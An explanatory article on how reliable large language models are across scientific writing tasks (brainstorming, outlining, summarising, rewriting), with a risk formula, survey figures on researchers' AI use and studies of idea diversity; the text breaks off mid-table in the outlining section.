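# Using large language models for scientific writing: how reliability and risk differ between tasks

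## Writing tasks and how a chat model carries them out

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions. A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose product built on an LLM that responds in text to requests typed in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers now use chat models at almost every stage of writing a paper, from finding an idea to checking the final draft.

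Claims in a scientific paper should be as broad and confident as the evidence allows, but no more, and every reference should lead to a real work that supports the sentence citing it. Chat models meet these standards much better in some writing tasks than in others, and most of the difference comes from how they generate text.

### How a chat model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the conversation so far, including anything the user has pasted into it, and on the model's parameters. These are billions of numbers that training adjusted to make the model good at predicting the text in a huge collection of books,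 web pages, papers and code.

A language model is first trained to continue documents, which does not make it answer questions reliably. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then on human preferences. Usually, people choose the better of two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores higher. Raters can tell in seconds whether an answer is clear, complete and friendly, but checking whether a reference exists takes a library search. Preference training therefore rewards fluent, helpful-sounding prose more dependably than it rewards accuracy, although developers also reward correct answers directly where a computer can check them, as in mathematics and programming.

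Predicting text well requires a great deal of information about the world, so a chat model's output is not usually wrong, and newer models make fewer errors than older ones. But the wording of an answer gives little sign of where the errors are. Suppose a researcher asks how many patients a certain trial enrolled. If the trial is famous, its size appears many times in the training text, and the right number is the most likely continuation. If the trial is obscure, the model still gives a number, probably one typical of such trials, and the sentence reads just as well. A person who writes fluently in the style of a field has usually spent years in it, but a chat model's fluency is not evidence of similar expertise.

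For *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight researchers, in fields from computer science to English, about how they use LLMs for literature reviews. Participants reported that the models invented papers and misattributed findings. One, who called the models "a daily toolkit", still checked everything: "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." Eight interviews cannot give an error rate, but they show that a researcher can use LLMs often without trusting them.

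If the researcher pastes the report of the obscure trial into the conversation, the number on the page becomes by far the most likely continuation. Many chat products now do something similar automatically through retrieval, fetching real documents and giving them to the model before it answers. Even then, the model generates each word of a summary or a polished sentence by prediction, so it can replace a "may" in the source with "is" where that reads more smoothly.

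### Tasks from open to grounded

The source text is the text the model works on, such as a draft paragraph or a paper to summarise. In a grounded task, the author can check the output against a source text. An open task has no source text, so the content has to come from the model's parameters. The table orders common writing tasks by how much they rely on the model for content, from most to least.

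| Task | What the author supplies | What the model must add | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | A topic or a question | Almost everything | A narrow range of ideas; false claims about what is new |
| Outlining | A topic, or notes and results | Order and headings, sometimes the points themselves | Omissions; a stock structure |
| Drafting and completing | Notes, or the text so far | Most of the sentences, often facts and references | False material |
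| Critical feedback | A full draft | The judgements and the knowledge behind them | Missed errors; false alarms |
| Summarising | One or more papers | Selection and wording | Omissions; altered claims |
| Rewriting | The author's own sentences | Wording only | Altered claims |

The table's order is rough because a task's position depends on the request. A summary is grounded if the author pastes in the whole paper but open if the author types only its title. Critical feedback is hard to place because the author can check some remarks against the draft, such as that two numbers disagree, while others, such as that the study lacks novelty, rest on outside knowledge.

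Most writing requests seem to sit towards the grounded end. Among ChatGPT users in general, about two-thirds of writing messages ask for changes to the user's own text, according to a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, as quoted in National Review. Scientists behave in a similar way even when they are looking for ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, used an automatic classifier to sort more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) that, among messages about ideas, the scientist supplied a specific problem in about 35% and an existing idea to refine in about 36%, and asked ChatGPT to propose the research question in only about 23%.

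### How a task goes wrong

The errors in the table need definitions, since they differ in how easily an author can notice them.

A model adds false material when its output contains a statement that is untrue or that nothing in the source text supports. The clearest case is a fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. False material is visible on the page, so an author who doubts it can look it up. A model alters a claim when the output covers the author's point but asserts something different. If the author asked only for better wording, the change is a meaning shift, and one common kind is certainty distortion, a change in how confidently the text expresses a claim. The new sentence may look fine, so the author can find the change only by comparing it with the old one. Researchers interviewed by Nogueira and colleagues described a worse case, in which a rewrite moved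 a citation from one phrase to another and attached a real reference to a claim it did not support.

Omissions are even harder to notice. A summary can leave out a paper's caveat about its small sample without containing a false sentence, and an author who has not read the paper has no reason to suspect a gap. It is harder still to notice when a model narrows an author's choice of ideas, because the problem lies in the list of suggestions as a whole. Each idea may be sound, but the list may cover fewer possibilities than the author would have come up with alone, or a hundred other authors may receive much the same list.

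Critical feedback can also fail in two other ways. The model can miss an error in the draft, or it can raise a false alarm (a false positive) by reporting an error where there is none. An author can take the time to investigate a false alarm, but a missed error leaves nothing to investigate, and the feedback on a flawed draft then looks the same as the feedback on a sound one.

### The risk of a task

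How often a model errs is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a task is. A better measure multiplies three quantities:

risk = chance of an error × chance that the author misses it × harm if it reaches print

The middle term is the chance of missing an error when there is one. If a task can go wrong in several ways, its risk is the sum of these products, one for each kind of error.

In an invented example, an author asks a chat model to write a paragraph on earlier work with five references, and then to polish a paragraph of the discussion section. The first paragraph contains a false reference 30 times in 100, but the author looks up every reference and overlooks a false one only 5 times in 100. Polishing alters a claim 10 times in 100, but the author, reading for style, overlooks the change 60 times in 100. Both errors have a harm of 5 on a scale of 10. The risk is 0.30 × 0.05 × 5 =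 0.075 for the references and 0.10 × 0.60 × 5 = 0.30 for the polishing. Polishing is therefore four times as risky, although it introduces errors only a third as often.

If a hurried author skips the look-up and a false reference gets through 80 times in 100, the risk of the references rises to 1.2, sixteen times what it was, even though the model is the same. Of the three terms, authors have the most direct control over the middle one, the chance that an error gets through.

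How much authors check AI output is uncertain. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, in which 80% said they always cross-check AI output and 83% had established practices for checking the sources of AI-generated citations. In the ChatGPT logs, Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after only about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for greater expertise. Both results can be true, since much checking happens outside the chat window. But researchers probably overstate how carefully they check, and false references do reach published papers.

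Harm is poorly described by a single number, because a clumsy sentence embarrasses one author while a wrong dose in a clinical paper may injure a patient. The formula also fits a narrow range of ideas badly, because the loss falls on a whole field and no individual author could have caught it. It is most useful for ranking tasks and for showing which of the three terms makes a task risky.

### What researchers use AI for

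The harm across science also depends on how often researchers hand each task to a model. Publishers have run most of the large surveys, and all of them show use rising. Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) reports that the share using any AI tool rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, and the share using one for research and publication tasks rose from 45% to 62%. *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025) gives a lower figure for AI use at work, 58%, up from 37% the year before. The journal *Nature* asked more narrowly what researchers had done for their own papers, and Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026) reports the answers. The largest survey of 2026 is in *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), from Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*.

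| Survey | Respondents | Use by task |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier, published November 2025 | Over 3,200 in 113 countries | Finding and summarising research 61%; literature reviews 51%; drafting grant proposals 41%; drafting papers or reports 38% |
| Wiley, August 2025 | 2,430 | Any research or publication task 62% |
| *Nature*, 2025, from Undark | 5,000 | Editing their own paper 28%; writing a first draft, translating a paper or summarising others' articles, around 8% |
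| Springer Nature, March 2026 | 10,480 in 117 countries or economies | Frequent use for gathering information and editing, nearly 50%; lower for reviewing papers |
| Oxford University Press, from Heaton, published September 2026 | Over 2,600 | Discovering research 55%; summarising it 46%; editing the write-up 45% |

The rows measure different things. Elsevier's 61% for a single task is larger than its 58% for AI use of any kind, so the task figures must describe a smaller group, most likely the AI users. If so, about 22% of all Elsevier's respondents draft papers with AI. *Nature* asked about a specific act, and Springer Nature about frequent use. People who answer a survey about AI may also have stronger views on it, for or against, than those who don't respond. Even so, finding, summarising and editing rank ahead of drafting in every survey that separates them.

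Researchers mostly use general-purpose chat models for these tasks. Such models made up 75.9% of the tools that respondents named in Springer Nature's survey, and 80% of Wiley's respondents used mainstream tools such as ChatGPT, compared with 25% who used AI research assistants. Usage logs show the same main activities as the surveys. In OpenAI's study, according to 智东西, reading and learning accounted for 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication for 27%. The study covered scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, so the figures show how keen users divide their messages, not what share of scientists use AI.

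Published papers suggest that surveys underestimate LLM use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) examined 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers for 379 words whose use jumped after ChatGPT appeared. It used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how many papers would contain each word without LLMs. The word "these" was expected in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. The extra 17 points are about a quarter of the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word, which puts the share of LLM-assisted abstracts at 25% or more. Combining many marker words gives an estimate rather than a lower bound, and by that estimate 89% of papers from December 2025 showed signs of LLM help somewhere in the text.

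In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for the Discussion section and 32% for the Methods. For all of 2025, it was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for other countries, which fits the idea that much of the help is with language. The method cannot distinguish paragraphs written by a model from those where a model only corrected the grammar, and it would overcount if scientists had started using the vocabulary themselves. Holzwarth and colleagues expect that influence on scientists' own writing to be smaller and slower than direct editing by LLMs.

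Press accounts often confuse approval of AI use with actual use. In *Nature*'s survey, according to the World Economic Forum's *Should AI write research papers?*, 90% of respondents accepted AI for editing or translating, while 28% said they had used it for editing. For writing all or part of a paper, 65% accepted AI, while around 8% said they had used it for a first draft. Some of that gap may reflect reluctance to admit using AI. In a 2025 survey of 1,017 researchers, a third had never disclosed their AI use when submitting or publishing (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026, *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*). Among the Oxford respondents, 46% used AI to summarise research, but only 20% trusted AI output and only 26% found AI-generated literature summaries accurate.

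## Brainstorming research ideas

Brainstorming is the most open of the writing tasks, since the model supplies nearly all the content. Many of its suggestions will be wrong, because the effect does not exist or because somebody tested it years ago. A wrong idea does little damage, because the researcher searches the literature, designs a study and collects data before publishing, and a false idea can fail at any of these steps. In terms of the risk formula, errors are common but few reach print.

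A bad idea mostly wastes time, sometimes a lot of it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out ideas in natural language processing, and each project took 103 hours on average. But researchers choose which idea to pursue and can drop the others without losing anything. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) argue that the value of a brainstorm therefore depends on its best idea. The best idea tends to be better when there are more ideas, when their average quality is higher and when they vary more.

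A narrow list is therefore the bigger danger. Twenty variations on one idea give the researcher roughly one chance at a good project, even if each looks sensible, and the researcher can't tell from the list which ideas are missing.

### Measuring idea diversity

Idea diversity is how different the ideas in a set are from one another, as distinct from how good each one is. The usual measure relies on an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. The distance between two ideas is 1 minus their similarity, and the diversity of a set is the average distance over all pairs:

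diversity = sum of (1 − similarity) over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Suppose a researcher wants to know why hospital staff skip hand washing, and a model suggests testing (A) reminder posters at the sinks, (B) reminder messages on phones and (C) moving the dispensers closer to the beds. As made-up values, the similarities might be 0.8 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.4 for B and C. The distances (1 minus each similarity) are then 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, and the diversity is their average, 0.5. If C were instead reminders over the loudspeakers, with a similarity of 0.8 to both A and B, all three distances and the diversity would be 0.2.

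Another approach is to sort the ideas into types and ask how evenly they spread. Normalised entropy does this on a scale from 0 to 1. With k types and a share p of the ideas in each,

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all types) ÷ log₂ k

If eight ideas are spread evenly across four possible types, the entropy is 1. If they are split evenly between two of those types, it is 0.5, and if all eight are of one type, it is 0.

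Average distance reacts to wording as well as meaning, so it can exaggerate how narrow a model's ideas are. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because they were phrased differently. An LLM's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Terwiesch and colleagues tested for this effect by having an LLM rewrite all 400 ideas in their main comparison, including the human ones. Between 80% and 90% of the gap between people and the model remained, so wording explains only a small part of it.

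### How narrow the ideas are

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, reanalysed experiments in which people worked on everyday creative problems with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts, and nine users independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from people without ChatGPT was unique. Across five experiments, the drop in diversity was statistically significant in 37 of 45 comparisons.

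A set of similar ideas can still contain very good ones. Terwiesch and colleagues took 200 ideas for student products from a 2021 business school course and asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, for 200 more. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. The students' ideas were more varied, with an average distance between ideas of 0.773, compared with 0.585 for those GPT-4 produced without examples to imitate.

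Shoppers can rate product ideas but not research ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared human and LLM ideas using 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, the researchers used an LLM to extract the core idea and identify four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked each for a new idea. Another LLM sorted every idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it used, with seven types of each. Its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 150 papers.

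Of the human ideas, 12.1% were meant to connect separate literatures or methods, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for the nine models. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. The human ideas were also spread more evenly over types of gap (entropy of 0.926, against 0.550 to 0.758 for the models). In a closer analysis of two models, Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence and found that the main verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of model ideas but 2.35% of human ones. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing a specific part of an existing method.

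The human ideas in this comparison had survived peer review, and reviewers may dislike papers that merely combine two things, so unpublished human ideas might look more like the models'. Giving a model several papers and asking for an idea also encourages it to combine them, although Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other prompts. The human ideas came from thousands of teams and each model's ideas from a single system, but the comparison is fair here because a field would face the same contrast if everyone in it consulted the same model.

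In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from questions that scientists had already chosen. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An LLM extracted the puzzle each preprint addressed, the surrounding facts and the authors' hypotheses. The team then gave 26 models only the puzzle and the facts and asked them for hypotheses. They invited the preprint authors to rate five of these on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, for a total of 25,139 sets of ratings.

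The models almost never proposed a null hypothesis, which here means a prediction that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular supplement does not improve memory. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so far less often. Even when the human authors had proposed a null, none of the models did in 90.6% of cases. Bao and colleagues suspect that this is because scientists seldom publish null results, so models seldom see them in training. The human authors could also draw on preliminary data and years of failed experiments, which no prompt can supply. The gap persisted, though, when the models received the paper's introduction or could search the web. A chat model is therefore unlikely to suggest to a researcher that an expected effect may be absent.

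Bao and colleagues found that the diversity of hypotheses depended on the type of model. Of the 26 models, 19 were ordinary chat models, which answer directly, and their hypotheses for a given paper clustered together. The other seven were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The spread of their hypotheses did not differ significantly from that of human authors.

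Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they switched on the thinking mode of two models. In Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model, the share of ideas about connecting things rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and entropy over idea types fell from 0.658 to 0.481. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed in the same direction, but less. The two teams measured different things and may both be right. Hypotheses can cover many topics while nearly all taking the same approach. Average distance would mostly reflect the variety of topics, while entropy over types would reflect the variety of approaches. The tasks differed too, since explaining a given puzzle leaves less room for "combine X with Y" ideas than working from a stack of papers does. Reasoning models may well cover a wider range of topics than chat models, but the evidence does not show that they use a wider range of approaches.

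### Why ideas converge, and what helps

Deng and colleagues attribute the convergence to two causes, shared knowledge and fixation. Different people know different things, so a birdwatcher asked for a fitness product idea may think of a hiking app that follows seasonal migration, which would not occur to a software engineer. An LLM learns from the writing of millions of people but blends it into one distribution, and training on averaged human preferences blends it further. Every new conversation then starts from the same distribution and tends towards the same likely answers.

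Fixation happens within a conversation because each new idea a model generates depends on the text so far. If the first suggestion is a device that tracks progress, the next several will probably track progress too. People also fixate, but different people in a group fixate on different things.

Terwiesch and colleagues tried a range of remedies on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with the same student product task. The table lists the average distance for each remedy, with the students and the older GPT-4 for comparison.

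| Source of the ideas | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, given a different random persona in each session | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, told to draft short ideas and then make them more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, plain request | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
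| GPT-4o, one idea from each of many separate sessions | 0.452 |

The last row fits the shared-knowledge account well. When the model writes a list, it can see its earlier suggestions and avoid repeating them, but in a fresh session it has none to avoid and gives one of its most common ideas. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept trying to be bold in the same few ways, particularly with scents. Using a different persona in each session, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, gives the model a different starting point.

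According to Deng and colleagues, a persona increases fixation because it stays in the conversation and holds the model to one viewpoint. They therefore combined personas with a three-step instruction: write short titles, revise the titles so that they differ, and only then expand them into full ideas. In experiments on fitness products, the combination produced the most diverse ideas of any condition, more diverse than people's. They measured diversity by sorting the ideas by meaning, which avoids the wording problem. They argue that personas of randomly chosen ordinary people should work better than those of famous innovators, because writers so often mention people like Steve Jobs and Elon Musk together that the model's associations with them overlap.

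Using a reasoning model is a less dependable remedy than any of these. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek V3, scored 0.752 on the student task against 0.700 for V3. But OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, came last among the models Terwiesch and colleagues tested, at 0.495, because a large share of its ideas were desk organisers. Generating more ideas helps somewhat. When the researchers increased the number of GPT-4o's ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling, though some student ideas remained far from anything the model produced.

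These experiments concern consumer products. For research ideas, the obvious addition to the prompt is the literature, which has mixed effects on diversity. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) generated 45,000 machine learning ideas, some from a topic alone and some from a topic plus eight papers. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas based on no papers. But pooled ideas from different sets of papers were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than pooled ideas based on no papers, for four of the five methods of choosing papers. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on every part of the proposal.

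A researcher who supplies papers should therefore change them between requests. The benefit may be shrinking, however. The 2026 versions of the same models produced more varied ideas without any papers, and supplying papers no longer added diversity on average.

### Which ideas are any good

LLMs can make new discoveries. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that people had tried and failed to prove for decades. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

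Mathematics suits machine-generated ideas because checking them is quick and reliable. A program can generate thousands of wrong attempts and discard them automatically, so false or repetitive ideas do little harm. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank fields by the strength of the available check. They put formal proof first, then code that can be run and tested, then physical experiments, and last the fields where the only check is another model's opinion. Only 38% of the 24 automated research systems they examined reported any method for checking whether an idea was new. Most researchers need weeks to check an idea, so they can try only a few, and it matters a great deal which ideas they consider and how they choose among them.

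*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) compared ideas from NLP researchers with ideas from an LLM system. The study involved more than 100 NLP researchers, and the expert reviewers weren't told which ideas came from the LLM. The Decoder's *AI generated research ideas are more novel but there is a catch* reports that in nearly 300 evaluations, the reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, but there were doubts about whether they were feasible.

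The system was much more elaborate than a chat window. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it retrieved relevant papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, according to the blog post *The Novelty Problem*. The experts therefore saw the highest-ranked ideas from a very repetitive set, whereas a researcher who types a single request gets ideas that haven't been filtered or ranked.

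The follow-up tested whether the ideas worked. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the first study. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the system, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the core method. Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

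| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once the projects were finished, scores for the AI ideas had fallen significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. This shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas on paper. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance, so the experiment does not establish that they were worse. A newer model might do better, but part of the problem is that reviewers' scores for an idea on paper were only weakly related to their peers' scores for the finished project.

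Some AI-generated research ideas appeal to experienced scientists. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated 4,451 AI-written project ideas for interest, and about a quarter received a 4 or 5 out of 5. Like judgements of novelty, these ratings were made before anyone had tried the ideas.

There is some evidence that an AI idea nobody else has had is more likely to be weak than neglected. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents the literature from four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The agents often picked the same problems as people but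 seldom the same concrete approaches. Experts also rated proposals and papers without knowing the source, and they gave the worst ratings to the proposals furthest from anything people had published. Expert ratings of untested ideas are fallible, however, as the work of Si and colleagues shows.

Asking a model to select the best ideas does not solve the problem. Bao and colleagues had three LLM judges rate hypotheses using the same instructions as the scientists. The scientists used the whole scale and rated weak ideas harshly, while the judges placed almost everything in the upper middle. Explicitly encouraging the judges to give extreme scores barely widened the spread. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of the qualities rated.

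The judges also rated LLM hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 to 4.36 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash). The scientists in the survey rated only AI hypotheses, so their ratings can't directly test that preference, but it is a concern if LLMs are used to screen AI ideas. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In biology, it picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time. By comparison, pairs of conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. General chat models lack this training, and they also have trouble judging the novelty of a finished draft.

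### Narrowing across science

If many researchers take ideas from similar models, fields could become narrower even though each researcher gains. The best evidence that this has begun comes from grant proposals. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied applications to the two main US funders of academic science, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used 5,700 confidential proposals from two universities and 131,000 public awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). They estimated how much of each abstract an LLM had written or altered from its vocabulary, and measured the abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before.

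Proposals with more LLM involvement were more similar to recently funded work. NSF awards with high involvement (75th percentile) ranked about five percentile points lower for distinctiveness than those with low involvement (25th percentile), and the difference at the NIH was about four points. Qian and colleagues compared proposals only with others by the same investigator, so the result does not come from conventional scientists using LLMs more.

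The style of LLM prose doesn't seem to explain the link either. When Qian and colleagues had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts' distinctiveness hardly changed. A third explanation is harder to rule out. The same person may use a chat model for a safe, routine application and write a daring one by hand, in which case the routine idea would explain the LLM use. The team presents the link as a correlation.

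The incentives do not discourage it. At the NIH, the same increase in LLM involvement was associated with a funding probability about four percentage points higher and about 5% more papers afterwards, but not with more highly cited papers. At the NSF, it had no detectable link with funding or output.

The pattern extends beyond grants. Hao and colleagues (2026, *Nature*), as summarised by Deng and colleagues, analysed more than 41 million research papers and found that AI tools raised individual scientists' productivity but shrank the range of topics scientists collectively explored. The tools went well beyond chat models and included machine learning for data analysis, so brainstorming can account for only part of the effect. Such methods draw scientists towards topics with plenty of data, regardless of where the idea came from.

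Bao and colleagues found that, across 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with no null statement fell until ChatGPT appeared and then rose. This fits the shortage of null hypotheses in their survey, but they could not tell which papers involved an LLM.

Their survey suggests that researchers themselves cause some of the narrowing. Respondents were more willing to pursue AI hypotheses that resembled their own work, and they gave a hypothesis's probability of being true more than twice as much weight as its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, however they rated them. So even when a reasoning model's ideas are as varied as those of a field's own scientists, the field may not widen if scientists keep choosing the familiar ones.

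## Outlining a paper

An outline is an ordered list of headings, often with subheadings or a note on what each part should argue. It contains few statements that could be false, and an author can read it in a minute. But a draft written from an outline usually keeps the outline's proportions and leaves out any topic missing from it.

### From a template to the material

The outline a model produces depends mostly on what the author gives it. Suppose a researcher has tested whether phone reminders make hospital staff wash their hands more often. She could give the model only the title, or she could give it her notes, which record that nurses washed more for only three weeks, that doctors never changed their habits, and that the dispensers on one ward broke in week four. For a review article on the same subject, she might instead give it 60 abstracts: 34 on reminders, 17 on where to put dispensers,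 7 on giving staff feedback and 2 on hand gel that damages skin.

| From the title | From the notes | From 60 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Introduction | Introduction |
| Methods | Methods, including the broken dispensers | Reminders |
| Results | Nurses: a rise that faded after three weeks | Where to put dispensers |
| Discussion | Doctors: no change | Feedback to staff |
| Conclusion | Why the effect faded | Conclusion |

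When a language model outlines a trial paper from only its title, the outline would suit almost any trial. If the model is given notes on the study, the headings contain the study's findings, and the model only orders and groups them. If it is given abstracts, the topics come from the literature, but the model decides which papers belong together.

Computer scientists have automated the approach in the last column with systems that write whole review articles, which they call surveys. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) describes a program that finds the 200 papers whose abstracts are closest in meaning to the topic, adds papers that at least two of these cite, and sorts the abstracts into six groups by similarity. An LLM summarises each group, writes an outline from the summaries, and revises it using the outlines of ten published reviews on related topics as models. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), the LLM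 instead keeps revising one outline as new batches of notes on papers arrive.

Giving a model papers doesn't help if they are poorly chosen. An earlier study, *SurveyGen* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2025), had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write new reviews on the topics of 120 highly cited reviews in biology, medicine, psychology and computer science. When the model had only the topic, 14.89% of its sections resembled a section of the published review. The figure was 12.22% with papers chosen for their similarity to the topic, and 24.76% with papers ranked by academic impact and variety as well as relevance.

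### Scoring an outline

The most common score counts how many headings match those of a human outline. Precision is the share of the model's headings that match a human one, and recall is the share of the human headings that the model found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × matching headings ÷ (human headings + model headings)

*STRUCTSURVEY* (Pedinotti and Santus, 2026) shows several machine outlines next to the human originals, including a pair for a review of how factually accurate LLMs are.

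| Human outline | Machine outline | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Introduction | Yes |
| Background | Understanding Factuality Issues | No |
| Evaluating Factuality | Evaluating LLM Factuality | Yes |
| Improving Factuality | Mitigating LLM Factuality Issues | Yes |
| Factuality of Multimodal LLMs | (nothing) | No |
| Challenges and Future Directions | Challenges and Future Directions | Yes |
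| Conclusion | Conclusion | Yes |

Judging by eye, five of the machine's six headings match five of the seven human ones, so precision is 0.83, recall is 0.71 and F1 is 2 × 5 ÷ 13 = 0.77. F1 would fall to 0.62 if a stricter judge treated "improving" and "mitigating" as different. With the original five matches, F1 is 0.67 if we leave out the introduction and conclusion, which almost every review has.

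In the SurveyAgent-HKA experiments, a program counted two headings as a match if the cosine similarity of their vectors was above 0.8. F1 ignores the order of headings, so shuffling an outline's sections would not change its score.

Tree edit distance accounts for the position of headings. It treats an outline as a tree, with subheadings branching from headings, and counts the fewest changes (adding, deleting or renaming a heading) needed to turn one tree into the other. Dividing by the number of headings in the larger tree gives a score from 0 (identical outlines) to 1. If a human outline has ten headings, and the machine's outline lacks two of them and renames a third, the distance is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. Moving a subheading to a different section increases the distance but doesn't change F1.

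The third method is to have an LLM judge score the outline against written criteria. The judge does not need a human outline, but without one it relies on its training for knowledge of the subject. For example, one criterion in *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) is whether an outline omits significant aspects of the topic, and the judge receives only the topic and the outline. It can therefore detect an omission only if its training covered the missing material.

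### How close models come

On 20 computer science reviews, SurveyAgent-HKA's main headings had an F1 of 38.43 out of 100, the highest of the six systems tested. The other five scored between 29.35 and 36.84, and the lead over the closest, SurveyX, was not statistically significant. SurveyAgent-HKA's score fell to 31.41 without the ten published outlines and to 35.09 without the grouping of papers.

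SurveyAgent-HKA proposed an average of 7.0 main headings per review, and the human authors used 7.4. On average, fewer than three of the system's headings matched the human ones (39.57% precision). Most matches were at the beginning and end of the review, where the introduction and conclusion are. If those two matched every time, an average of less than one heading per review would have matched in between. For subheadings, the paper reports an F1 of 22.17 in its main results and 33.42 in its closer analysis of outlines, without explaining the difference.

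The gap is much smaller when LLMs judge the outlines. *Meow* (Ma, Shan and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to outline a review from the titles and abstracts of its references. It tested this model and several general models on 100 recent reviews from many fields. An LLM judge gave each outline up to 10 points on each of five criteria. The table shows the total score, the score on one criterion, and the tree edit distance from the human outline.

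| Outline by | Total (out of 50) | Space matches importance (out of 10) | Distance from human outline |
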